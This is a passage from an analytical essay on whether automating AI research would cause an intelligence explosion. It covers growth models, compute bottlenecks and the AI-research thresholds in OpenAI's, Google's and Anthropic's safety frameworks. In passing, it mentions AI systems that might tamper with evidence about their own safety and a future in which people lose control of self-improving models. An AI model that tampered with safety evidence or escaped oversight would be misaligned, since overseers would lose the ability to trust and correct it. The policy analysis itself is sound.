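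All of these estimates hold the stock of chips fixed, mainly to see what software could do alone, but AI could also help design chips and build factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives roughly even odds that the software loop alone would keep progress accelerating, as does *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. It gives odds of 65% for a loop through better chip technology and 80% for a loop through producing more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the effects of research in other fields and of a richer economy that can pay for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and just 5% of other sectors automated, growth reaches a vertical asymptote within six years.

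### Infinite growth and the length of one round

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite. A model can be useful for a while and then break down, just as exponential growth describes an epidemic well only at the start. But he also thinks the usual models make a vertical asymptote look easier to reach than it is.

The formula is part of the problem, because when growth depends on a power of *A*, as in Jones's model, any lasting acceleration leads to an asymptote. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many fit into 15 months. Ord gives an alternative in which *A* increases at a rate of *A* × log *A*. It then grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at any given time. This could roughly happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. Ord admits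 that the possibility is narrow and that duplicated work or harder problems could easily rule it out.

Ord's more important point is that an AI system has to exist before it can help build the next one, whereas Jones's formula feeds every improvement back into research the moment it appears. Ord calls the time needed for one round of this loop the generation time. Suppose the level of AI starts at 2 and each round adds the square of the current level. Over four rounds, the level rises from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is extraordinarily fast, but if every round takes six months, the level never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Under the continuous version of the same rule, the level would become infinite before the first round was over.

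A vertical asymptote requires the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Rounds of a year, six months, three months and so on all fit into two years, but rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on don't fit into any finite time. Ord proves that if the rounds shrink fast enough, even small and diminishing improvements produce an asymptote, as long as they add up without limit. If the rounds don't shrink fast enough, no improvement per round is large enough to produce one.

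He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades, and training a leading model takes months. An AI agent might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects the gains from such changes to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. If generations have a minimum length and each one multiplies capability by a fixed amount, progress would speed up as machines took over from people, then continue exponentially at a much faster rate than before, and finally level off near some limit.

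Eth and Davidson had found the delay from training less of an obstacle. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, a developer could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a model with ten times the effective compute. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulations, the chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed. This is compatible with Ord's result, because training runs might shrink from months to weeks and allow several years of rapid acceleration, even if they could never shrink to nothing. His argument is therefore strong against a literal asymptote but much weaker against a very large rise in capability.

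An explosion would be harder to recognise because it depends on the whole future course of growth. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth is heading for an asymptote without strong assumptions about the formula. An *r* above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, but it could fall later, and an *r* below 1 could rise above it. He suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning.

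The choice of measure can also make a limited improvement look infinite. If an AI system stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, while its success rate only reaches 100%. Ord has the same worry about METR's time horizon, a popular measure of how long a task AI can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon on routine computer work might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

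In Ord's view, none of this makes automated research safe. If AI made progress ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, the progress curve would keep its shape and no explosion would follow. But people would still have to deal with a decade's worth of AI progress every year.

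## The argument that the thresholds assume an explosion

A developer could worry about Ord's steady tenfold speed-up without expecting an intelligence explosion. The case against AI research thresholds depends on denying this. In full, it has four premises:

1. A developer should attach costly responses to a threshold only if crossing it makes severe harm substantially more likely.
2. Automating AI research makes severe harm more likely only by making AI progress much faster.
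3. It would make progress much faster only through a software intelligence explosion.
4. The evidence does not support expecting such an explosion.

The conclusion is that developers have no good reason to halt work, or to pay for exceptional security, just because a model can do AI research.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because an event can add a lot of risk without being likely. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% without an explosion and 20% with one, and that full automation has a one in ten chance of setting one off. An explosion would then be unlikely, but automation would still raise the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 2.9%. The increase would stay below a tenth of the original risk only if the chance of an explosion were below about one in 200. So the critic has to show that an explosion is very unlikely, which is much harder than showing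 that nobody has proved it will happen, and most of the estimates in the previous section were close to even odds.

Premise 3 is also doubtful, because in the growth model described earlier, automation can produce several years' worth of progress in one year while the pace is already falling.

### What the critics have said

The four premises are a reconstruction, and each critic has argued for only part of it. The philosopher David Thorstad, for example, doubts that self-improvement would keep accelerating for long, which is close to premise 4.

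David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, reached a similar conclusion from the state of the market. He announced on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprints his statement in full and endorses it. Sacks said that the doomers' predictions depended on a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself and leave its rivals far behind. Instead, he said, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were beginning to specialise. He added that people still had to set the models' goals, give them context and check their output, though he allowed that the situation could change.

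Sacks's evidence counts against the idea that one company had already begun to pull far ahead of the others in August 2025. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation, which no company had reached. Several companies could also automate their research at about the same time, then speed up together while their models kept overtaking one another. Sacks didn't mention safety frameworks or thresholds. His greatest fear was that corporate and state power would combine, which he thought more likely if one company won outright. Someone with that fear might want to know if a company was close to automating its research, since this is one way it could win.

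John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is sceptical in a more modest way. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), he says that the fear of recursive self-improvement rests largely on the idea of a runaway superintelligence. On what he considers a more grounded view, a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because developers use each generation of models to write code for the next. He says that researchers' attempts to get models to train and improve new AI systems have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, replies in the same article that companies are now much closer to the big leaps.

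Thickstun comes closest to premise 3, but he is describing why people are afraid. They might have other good reasons to be afraid, even if they don't think about those reasons much.

Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls an explosion the "most bullish case" in a range of outcomes. In that case, superintelligence arrives within a few months, or at most a couple of years, of automated research beginning in earnest. This doesn't support premise 4, because Ball is saying that an explosion could happen. A member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects an explosion, replied that people shouldn't look for one yet. They put the overall speed-up from AI at the time at less than 50%, and expected the explosion at roughly the point of full automation.

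That reply helps explain why sceptics find the thresholds suspicious. Anthropic and Google have both set a threshold at full automation, the point where believers in an intelligence explosion expect it to start.

### Three meanings of "presuppose"

The claim that a threshold presupposes an explosion could be about its definition, its justification or the beliefs of the people who wrote it.

A threshold's definition presupposes an intelligence explosion if it makes no sense without one. An example would be "The model has started an intelligence explosion." If explosions are impossible, no model can reach this threshold, so it has no use.

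A justification presupposes an intelligence explosion if the developer's reasons for having the threshold depend on one happening. Without an explosion, models might still reach a clearly worded threshold, but nobody would have a good reason to respond.

Finally, the authors may have believed that an explosion was coming, but that belief matters least to whether the threshold is a good idea. If a homeowner buys a smoke alarm because she is wrongly convinced that her wiring is about to catch fire, the alarm will still detect a fire in the kitchen.

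A reader can test for the first two meanings by removing from a developer's text any suggestion that AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, while still allowing that automation could move progress to a faster, steady pace. The reader can then check whether the definition still works and what reason is left for the response.

### OpenAI and recursive self-improvement

The wording of OpenAI's Critical threshold looks like the critics' best evidence, but the threshold's two indicators don't require an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's framework describes a model at this level as "capable of recursively self improving", and recursive self-improvement is the process behind an intelligence explosion. OpenAI explains, though, that the phrase means fully automated AI research. Neither indicator measures whether each round of improvement comes faster than the last, so a company could have a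 superhuman research agent and still make progress at a steady pace.

The fivefold speed-up could come from a single jump. If software normally supplies half of AI progress, it would have to improve nine times as fast as usual, which is only a little above Davidson and Houlden's median guess for the initial jump. The faster pace would have to last for several months, but it wouldn't have to keep rising.

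OpenAI has also used the term more strictly. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes fully autonomous recursive self-improvement as AI systems independently driving one generation of more capable AI after another. He says that this isn't happening and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. He says that agents which do several days of a skilled researcher's work are not an example of it, though they are evidence of where things are heading. He says OpenAI aims to build automated researchers that work under human supervision.

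Lehane's description of recursive self-improvement excludes a company whose researchers still direct the work, but the framework's definition includes such a company if a model makes its progress five times as fast for several months. ABC News notes a similar disagreement between companies, some of which use the term for any contribution by AI to improving models. A developer's use of the term is therefore poor evidence that it has an intelligence explosion in mind.

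OpenAI's reason for its Critical threshold, that new risks could outpace its oversight, also mostly holds without an intelligence explosion. Suppose its reviewers can just about keep up with one new generation of models a year. Five a year would overwhelm them, whether or not the pace rose to ten the year after.

OpenAI's reason for the threshold does depend on speed, however. If a superhuman research agent were so expensive that OpenAI could run only a few copies, progress might hardly change. The model would still meet the leading indicator and OpenAI would have to halt development, but its stated worry about acceleration would give it little reason to do so. OpenAI might have other reasons to halt, but its entry for the threshold doesn't include them. So on OpenAI's account, something like premise 2 is true, namely that automated research is dangerous because it is fast.

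The same argument applies to OpenAI's lower threshold, High, which the company justifies as a time to prepare for Critical. If Critical is worth worrying about only with a large acceleration, then preparing for it is worthwhile only with one too.

### Plausible and likely dangers

OpenAI doesn't claim that an explosion, or even a major acceleration, is likely. It requires the danger to be "plausible", with a causal pathway to severe harm. A model at the Critical level presents "a meaningful risk" of a new kind of threat. A danger can meet both standards even if it will probably never materialise, so a critic who shows only that an explosion is improbable hasn't shown that OpenAI broke its own rules.

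The critic could fairly reply that this standard is too easy to meet. Almost any powerful technology has some conceivable pathway to disaster, and halting development is a drastic response to a pathway that is only conceivable. OpenAI's other criteria are supposed to narrow the list. One is that OpenAI can measure the capabilities that closely track the danger, and the AI research threshold is open to criticism on this point.

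*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI's threshold on this point, though from the opposite side to Sacks. It points out that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational improvement", gives no way to compare one release with another and doesn't specify how long "several months" is. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category for which the safety report on GPT-5.5 listed no outside evaluators.

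Its main complaint is that the lagging indicator would come too late, after seven months at five times the normal pace had produced 35 months, or about three years, of progress. It proposes that OpenAI halt when its models succeed half the time, by METR's measure, on tasks that would take a person two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. This complaint doesn't depend on an explosion either, because a constant fivefold pace is enough to produce the three years of progress.

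### Google's highest security level

Google recommends its strongest security, RAND's level 4, for an automated AI researcher, and its reason is harder to separate from an intelligence explosion. For models that could help with biological weapons or hacking, Google recommends only level 2+, which is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.

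Google's reason is that someone who stole the automated researcher, and had enough computing power, might reach capabilities far beyond the others on its list "in a short amount of time". That could be catastrophic if nobody could defend against rapidly improving and possibly superhuman AI systems. Google considers the danger serious enough to accept security that substantially slows innovation.

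Part of this reason holds even without an explosion. If automation brought one large jump in research speed, a thief with many chips might still make several years of progress in one year. But the case for level 4 gets weaker as the jump gets smaller. If the stolen model only let the thief do research at the ordinary pace, the thief would still gain an excellent research staff, but other people would have much longer to prepare. Google doesn't say how short "a short amount of time" is, so it is hard to tell how large a jump its reason requires.

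Some of the difference between the security levels can also be explained by who would want to steal the model. Google expects its biological threshold to matter most for people with low or medium resources, who probably couldn't steal a well-guarded model. States might want a model that can hack, but Google expects defenders to use AI too and society to adapt. An automated AI researcher would be most useful to someone with a lot of computing power, such as a state, and such thieves are the hardest to stop. This explanation would hold even if AI progress never accelerated.

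Anthropic recommends that the industry use roughly Level 4 security for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. A company could therefore need that level of security for its weapons threshold alone, even without runaway AI progress.

Google recommends security level 3 at its acceleration threshold. Its reason is easier to defend without assuming an explosion, since a stolen model could help a thief develop stronger ones even if progress stayed steady. Google stops at level 3 because it expects the speed-up to come from models combined with a company's tools and procedures, which a thief wouldn't get by stealing the model.

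### Anthropic and "even greater acceleration"

The second way to meet Anthropic's threshold is worded most like a description of an intelligence explosion, because a doubling of progress counts toward it only if the trend points to "even greater acceleration".

This still describes something much weaker than an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI takes over research gradually. Progress might run at twice the old pace this year, three times next year, and four times once AI did all the research. It might then stay at that pace. In the first year the trend would point to further acceleration, so Anthropic could reach its threshold even though no explosion would follow.

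The clause also makes the threshold harder to reach. Someone who thinks acceleration always fades should expect Anthropic to see it fade and therefore not cross the threshold by this route. Anthropic is checking for acceleration here rather than assuming it.

Anthropic's expectations may be wrong, and it can act on them, as it did when it declared the threshold met in November 2026. Zinner notes that the company had published its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before, and that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. A sceptic about acceleration could reasonably dispute the company's forecast without objecting to the threshold's definition.

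Without the assumption of an explosion, Anthropic has more reasons left for its threshold than OpenAI does. Anthropic's fear that all the other threats would develop very quickly depends on speed, as OpenAI's reason does. But its recommendations for the industry at this threshold also cover employees who misuse unrestricted internal models and AI systems that might tamper with the evidence about their own safety. Those problems could arise in a company whose research was fully automated but no faster than before. Anthropic therefore has some reasons for the first route, through replacing the research staff, that don't require premise 2, let alone premise 3.

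Premise 1 also fits Anthropic's threshold badly. METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and agreed that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then, and saw no contradiction between the two judgements.

### Three futures

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, shows what the company believes about an intelligence explosion more clearly than its policy does. The essay describes three possible futures.

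In the first future, progress stalls. Great researchers may have judgement that models can't acquire from more compute and data, and the field would then need a new idea to continue. Chips or electricity may also run short. Favaro and Clark still expect large changes as people put existing models to use. They cite a project using Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks. They include this future "for completeness" but think it unlikely, because every capability Anthropic can measure has kept improving along the same curve.

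In the second scenario, AI does most AI development while people choose the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people. But bottlenecks would still limit the pace, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already hit one bottleneck, because its staff now produce code faster than people can review it. Favaro and Clark think the company is probably heading toward this scenario.

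In the third case, AI systems design and build their own successors, and people mostly oversee and check the work. Favaro and Clark are least certain about how alignment would go here. The models might find better ways to make AI safe, or the occasional bad behaviour of present models might worsen with each generation until people lost control.

Anthropic's threshold would probably matter in two of these three futures. If progress stalled, models probably wouldn't reach it by either route, and the company would have spent money on tests and preparation. In the second, people would still choose the research, so models couldn't replace the entire staff, but the pace of progress might double. In the third, models could replace the staff.

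Even the third future need not be an intelligence explosion. Favaro and Clark write that its pace would depend entirely on the available compute or on how fast AI systems found more efficient algorithms, but they don't say which. There might be a software intelligence explosion if better algorithms set the pace, but not if compute did, because progress could then go no faster than new chips arrived.

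The critics' charge is partly right as a claim about belief. Favaro and Clark expect AI to speed up AI research more and more. They argue that this would happen even if Claude never became good at choosing research problems, because each person could direct much more work. But they write that full recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable", and they don't treat an explosion as the only future worth preparing for. OpenAI's first framework also warned that an explosion could happen, but didn't predict one.

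### A stronger version of the argument

The critics could avoid many of these objections by leaving out the explosion and arguing that full automation wouldn't make AI progress much faster, because research would still have to wait for chips, experiments, data or human decisions. If that were true, OpenAI would lose its stated reason for the Critical threshold, Google would lose most of its case for level 4, and Anthropic would be unlikely to reach its threshold by the second route. Anthropic would still have its concerns about employees and untrustworthy AI systems.

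This version is also harder to defend. A critic who argues that the thresholds are wrong about speed has to show that there would be no large jump at all, whereas someone can doubt an explosion just by thinking that progress would slow down again after automation.

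## Whether limited computing power would prevent an explosion

The main argument that full automation would hardly speed up AI progress is that computing power is limited. AI researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method works, so they train one model with it and another without it, and compare the results. If a company had a million automated researchers and no extra chips, it would have far more ideas to test but no more computing power to test them with.

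These tests take up most research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and other runs that didn't feed directly into a released model, and 10% on final training runs. Automated researchers draw on the same supply of chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

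Some ideas also look useless until someone tries them on a large model. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory language models use. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mostly on small models that had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. It became important only as models grew.

### A ceiling on research effort

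Whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put it into a standard formula for research effort. *K* is research compute, *L* is research labour (human or automated), and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute:

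research effort = (γ × *K*^((σ − 1) ÷ σ) + (1 − γ) × *L*^((σ − 1) ÷ σ))^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, even unlimited labour runs into a ceiling. The simplest case is σ = 0.5 with equal weights, where the formula becomes:

research effort = 1 ÷ (½ × 1/*K* + ½ × 1/*L*)

If *K* and *L* both start at 1, research effort is also 1. With 1,000 times as much labour, the second term nearly vanishes and research effort rises to just under 2. The first term doesn't depend on labour, so no amount of extra labour can raise research effort above 2.

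With equal weights, the ceiling for any σ below 1 is 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)) times the starting level. That is 2 times at σ = 0.5, 16 times at 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9. The table also shows how far a company gets with finite labour. Its third column uses the 900-fold increase from Davidson and Houlden's scenario.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 900 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
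| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 16 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | no ceiling |

If software progress speeds up in proportion to research effort, these figures are also the speed-ups. Duplicated work would make them smaller.

The value of σ therefore affects which thresholds a company could reach without new chips. If σ is 0.5, software could never improve three times as fast as before, which is roughly the speed-up that Anthropic's acceleration route requires. Anthropic and Google could still reach their thresholds for full automation, though. If σ is 0.8, 900 times the labour would be more than enough for Anthropic's acceleration route, but slightly too little for the ninefold speed-up in software that OpenAI's lagging indicator would probably require.

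The ceilings depend heavily on the weights. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company spends efficiently, the weight on each input equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the weight on labour is a third instead of a half, the ceilings at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 fall to 1.5, 5 and 38.

An explosion requires progress to keep accelerating, so a high ceiling isn't enough. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion too. If σ is above 1, the returns to research, *r*, must exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by the weight on labour must exceed 1, so with equal weights on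 labour and compute, *r* must exceed 2. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 isn't directly comparable with this threshold of 2, because they had already reduced their estimate to allow for fixed compute.

### Estimates from factories and AI companies

Sceptics have taken values of σ from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, quotes an Epoch AI argument that uses an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, that value would limit research effort to about five times its starting level. Davidson reports that economists' estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the limit anywhere from 2 to 100 times the starting level.

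He gives several reasons to distrust these figures for AI research. The ratio of labour to capital in the data often varies only about twofold, while automation could multiply research labour by hundreds or thousands. The data also cover only changes in the number of workers, not large increases in how clever they are or how fast they think. Economists tend to find higher values over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise their work to suit the inputs they have. Automated researchers might do this in a laboratory within days or weeks.

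These are good reasons to distrust 0.7, but they don't provide a better number. Davidson's range, from about 0.83 to 1, comes mainly from his judgement that lower values imply implausibly low ceilings. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. If they were assuming the same chips, a sixfold gain would rule out any σ below about 0.72 with equal weights, but eight guesses are weak evidence.

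Davidson also argues that it matters little where σ lies within his range until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula suggests that it matters sooner, since with 1,000 times the labour, research effort rises about 10-fold at the bottom of his range and 32-fold at the top. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40% once he allows for limited compute. His definition is demanding, as it requires effective training compute to increase at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware.

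Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company should use more compute per employee, and the increase should be larger if compute can easily do the job of staff. Compute did get much cheaper relative to wages, and research compute per employee rose so steeply that they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean there is no ceiling.

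They then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Compute was getting cheaper, but the largest runs were growing so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as if they had no good alternative. The estimate of σ in this model was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

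The same data therefore support both sides of the dispute, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time. They assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI. A different constant share would give the same σ, but a share that changed over time would distort both estimates. They warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong", because it in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed.

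The first estimate is sensitive to how compute is priced and which years are included. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, σ fell from above 1 to 0.89. They describe this result as similar to the others, but it implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49, with a margin of error wide enough to include values well below 1.

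Opinion had not settled a year later. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute "mixed". The 22 authors, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, generally take the prospect of an explosion seriously. They accept that the limited data are evidence against a software explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but say that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way.

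### Whether small experiments are enough

Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. If they could learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, a company could do a thousand useful experiments with the compute for one. That would greatly loosen the limit that compute places on research, but only once. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed multiple like this doesn't affect whether an explosion is possible. To keep progress accelerating, automated researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from runs that are smaller and smaller relative to the large models.

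Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that the largest models improve at the same time, so the company can run no more experiments near the frontier than before. Davidson points out that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments near that size fell, yet algorithms kept improving.

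This would be strong evidence against a bottleneck if the improvement came from new ideas alone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study by a team at MIT, gives a reason to doubt that it did. It compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that the transformer largely replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run.

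The team extended this trend to the much larger training runs of 2023. At that size, an early form of the transformer would be about 350 times as efficient as the LSTM. A better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data would multiply efficiency by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct. In very small training runs, all the progress in algorithms over the same period might have multiplied efficiency by only about 20.

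Much of the apparently steady stream of discoveries may therefore be one discovery whose benefit grew as companies bought more chips. That benefit would stop growing if compute stopped growing. Algorithms could then have appeared to improve steadily even while a shortage of large experiments held back new ideas, which weakens Davidson's argument from history.

The 350-fold figure is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the team acknowledges that more careful tuning of the LSTM might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates of about threefold yearly progress for pre-training and about tenfold for the whole process of building a model. The tenfold estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If it is right, much of the recent progress came from later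 stages of development, where progress might depend less on scale, or more.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because their employers kept buying more chips. A company that expects ten times the compute in two years has little reason to look for methods that get more out of today's supply. If the supply stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that work well in small runs, as some academic laboratories do now. On this view, the historical record is weak evidence of what automated researchers could do with a fixed supply, because hardly anyone with a large supply has had to manage without more.

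DeepSeek comes close to being an example. The Chinese company faced American export controls and trained its V3 model with about 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta used about 31 million hours, on more powerful chips, for the largest version of Llama 3.1. Josephson credits DeepSeek's better algorithms, but adds that the most valuable of them work best at large scale. In his own tests on a model with 165 million parameters, three widely used improvements that work at any size gave a combined gain of only 3.5 times. He attributes a gain of 10 to 50 times or more to the transformer in large models.

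Josephson concludes that a software explosion would be harder to achieve than it seems. But he also thinks that leading companies can identify the valuable methods with medium-sized experiments, on dozens or hundreds of chips. A company that had just automated its research would own far more chips than that. His evidence shows that research needs a large stock of compute, but it is weaker evidence that the stock has to keep growing.

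### Better-chosen experiments

Labour could also replace compute by reducing the number of wasted runs. A training run that fails because of a bug uses computing time and teaches researchers little. Automated researchers could check the code more carefully beforehand, but this gain is limited. If bugs spoil a third of all runs, eliminating them would yield only 1.5 times as many useful runs from the same chips. Choosing better experiments might save much more compute.

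*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this. It gave each model eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model. The model could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI system, the same in every trial, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the study compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

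The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts did, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This multiplier has doubled about every three months for the best models since December 2025. In the formula, choosing better experiments has the same effect as adding compute. At σ = 0.5, a multiplier of 2.3 would raise the ceiling from 2 to 4.6, so software could improve three times as fast without any new chips.

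Frontier research is a harder setting because researchers often lack a clear score like the one the models in *TasteVal* could use to check their progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier for an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. If Opus 5.5 lost half its advantage in the same way, the ceiling would be back at about 2.3. However, the drop wasn't statistically significant with only four tasks, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts always had a score.

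The multiplier also mostly reflects how quickly a model matches the experts, rather than how far it can surpass them. The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested directly whether more thinking can replace experiments. They made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran instead of waiting for the results. They estimated that this made its compute 1.38 times as effective, for 53% more total cost, but the interval for that estimate ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

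In another test, models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by late 2030.

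When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the chance of an explosion driven only by better research judgement rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that a trend from small tasks on one chip carries over to research on thousands of chips.

### Measuring substitution directly

A company could learn more about σ by varying the inputs to its own research. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue for this approach in Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They think the historical data are too weak to settle the matter. For example, counts of published papers miss ideas from other fields, and figures on a company's own staff and chips leave out the outside research it uses.

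In the version of such an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and see how much each team achieved. This would be expensive, so the company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of moving people around. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

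Doubling labour may be too small a change to reveal much. With equal weights, it raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. A manager could hardly guess accurately enough to tell these apart, even though only the lower value makes an explosion practically impossible. Ten times the labour would raise research effort 1.8-fold or 4.3-fold, a difference that is much easier to detect. AI makes a tenfold increase in labour affordable, which hiring people never did, so companies may be able to run a useful version of this experiment before they have fully automated their research.

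### A growing stock of chips

All the ceilings above assume a fixed stock of compute, but the stock is growing quickly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. That was down from roughly sixfold in 2023 and below the 3.3-fold figure that Cunningham and colleagues had cited a month earlier.

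With σ at 0.5, the ceiling rises in proportion to research compute. A company with more than enough automated researchers would need only 50% more research compute to raise the ceiling from 2 to 3. If its research compute grew 2.5-fold a year, that would take a little over five months. Anthropic could therefore reach its acceleration threshold even if compute were a severe bottleneck, provided ideas did not become much harder to find in the meantime.

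The faster pace might not last. If labour is so plentiful that only compute limits research, research effort grows as fast as research compute, and software progress eventually settles at a steady rate that depends on *r*. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year and *r* at 1.2, software would improve about threefold a year (2.5^1.2), roughly the current estimate for pre-training. With *r* at 2, it would improve about sixfold a year. Automation would then bring a burst of progress, followed by steady growth at roughly today's rate or perhaps faster.

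New chips would help less if companies used them to make their largest training runs bigger. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, research progress depends on how many experiments of nearly that size a company has enough compute to run. If research compute and the largest runs both grow 2.5-fold, that number stays the same. The company would have to limit the growth of its largest models to run more of these experiments on its new chips.

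Growth in compute also makes it harder to tell how much of an acceleration comes from automation, which Anthropic has to judge under its second route. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, doubling compute alone raises research effort by a third, unlimited labour alone doubles it, and the two together quadruple it. Most of that gain requires both inputs, so there is no single correct share to attribute to automation.

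The "software-only" assumption is still useful for asking what AI could do before anyone had time to build more factories and data centres. But a low σ doesn't rule out every kind of intelligence explosion, because progress could keep accelerating if the supply of chips grew at an increasing rate. For this reason, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats the feedback loops through chip technology and chip production separately from the software loop.

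The chip loops depend on manufacturing and construction, which usually take years, and on people's willingness to live near data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

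## Whether data, judgement and human work would slow automated research

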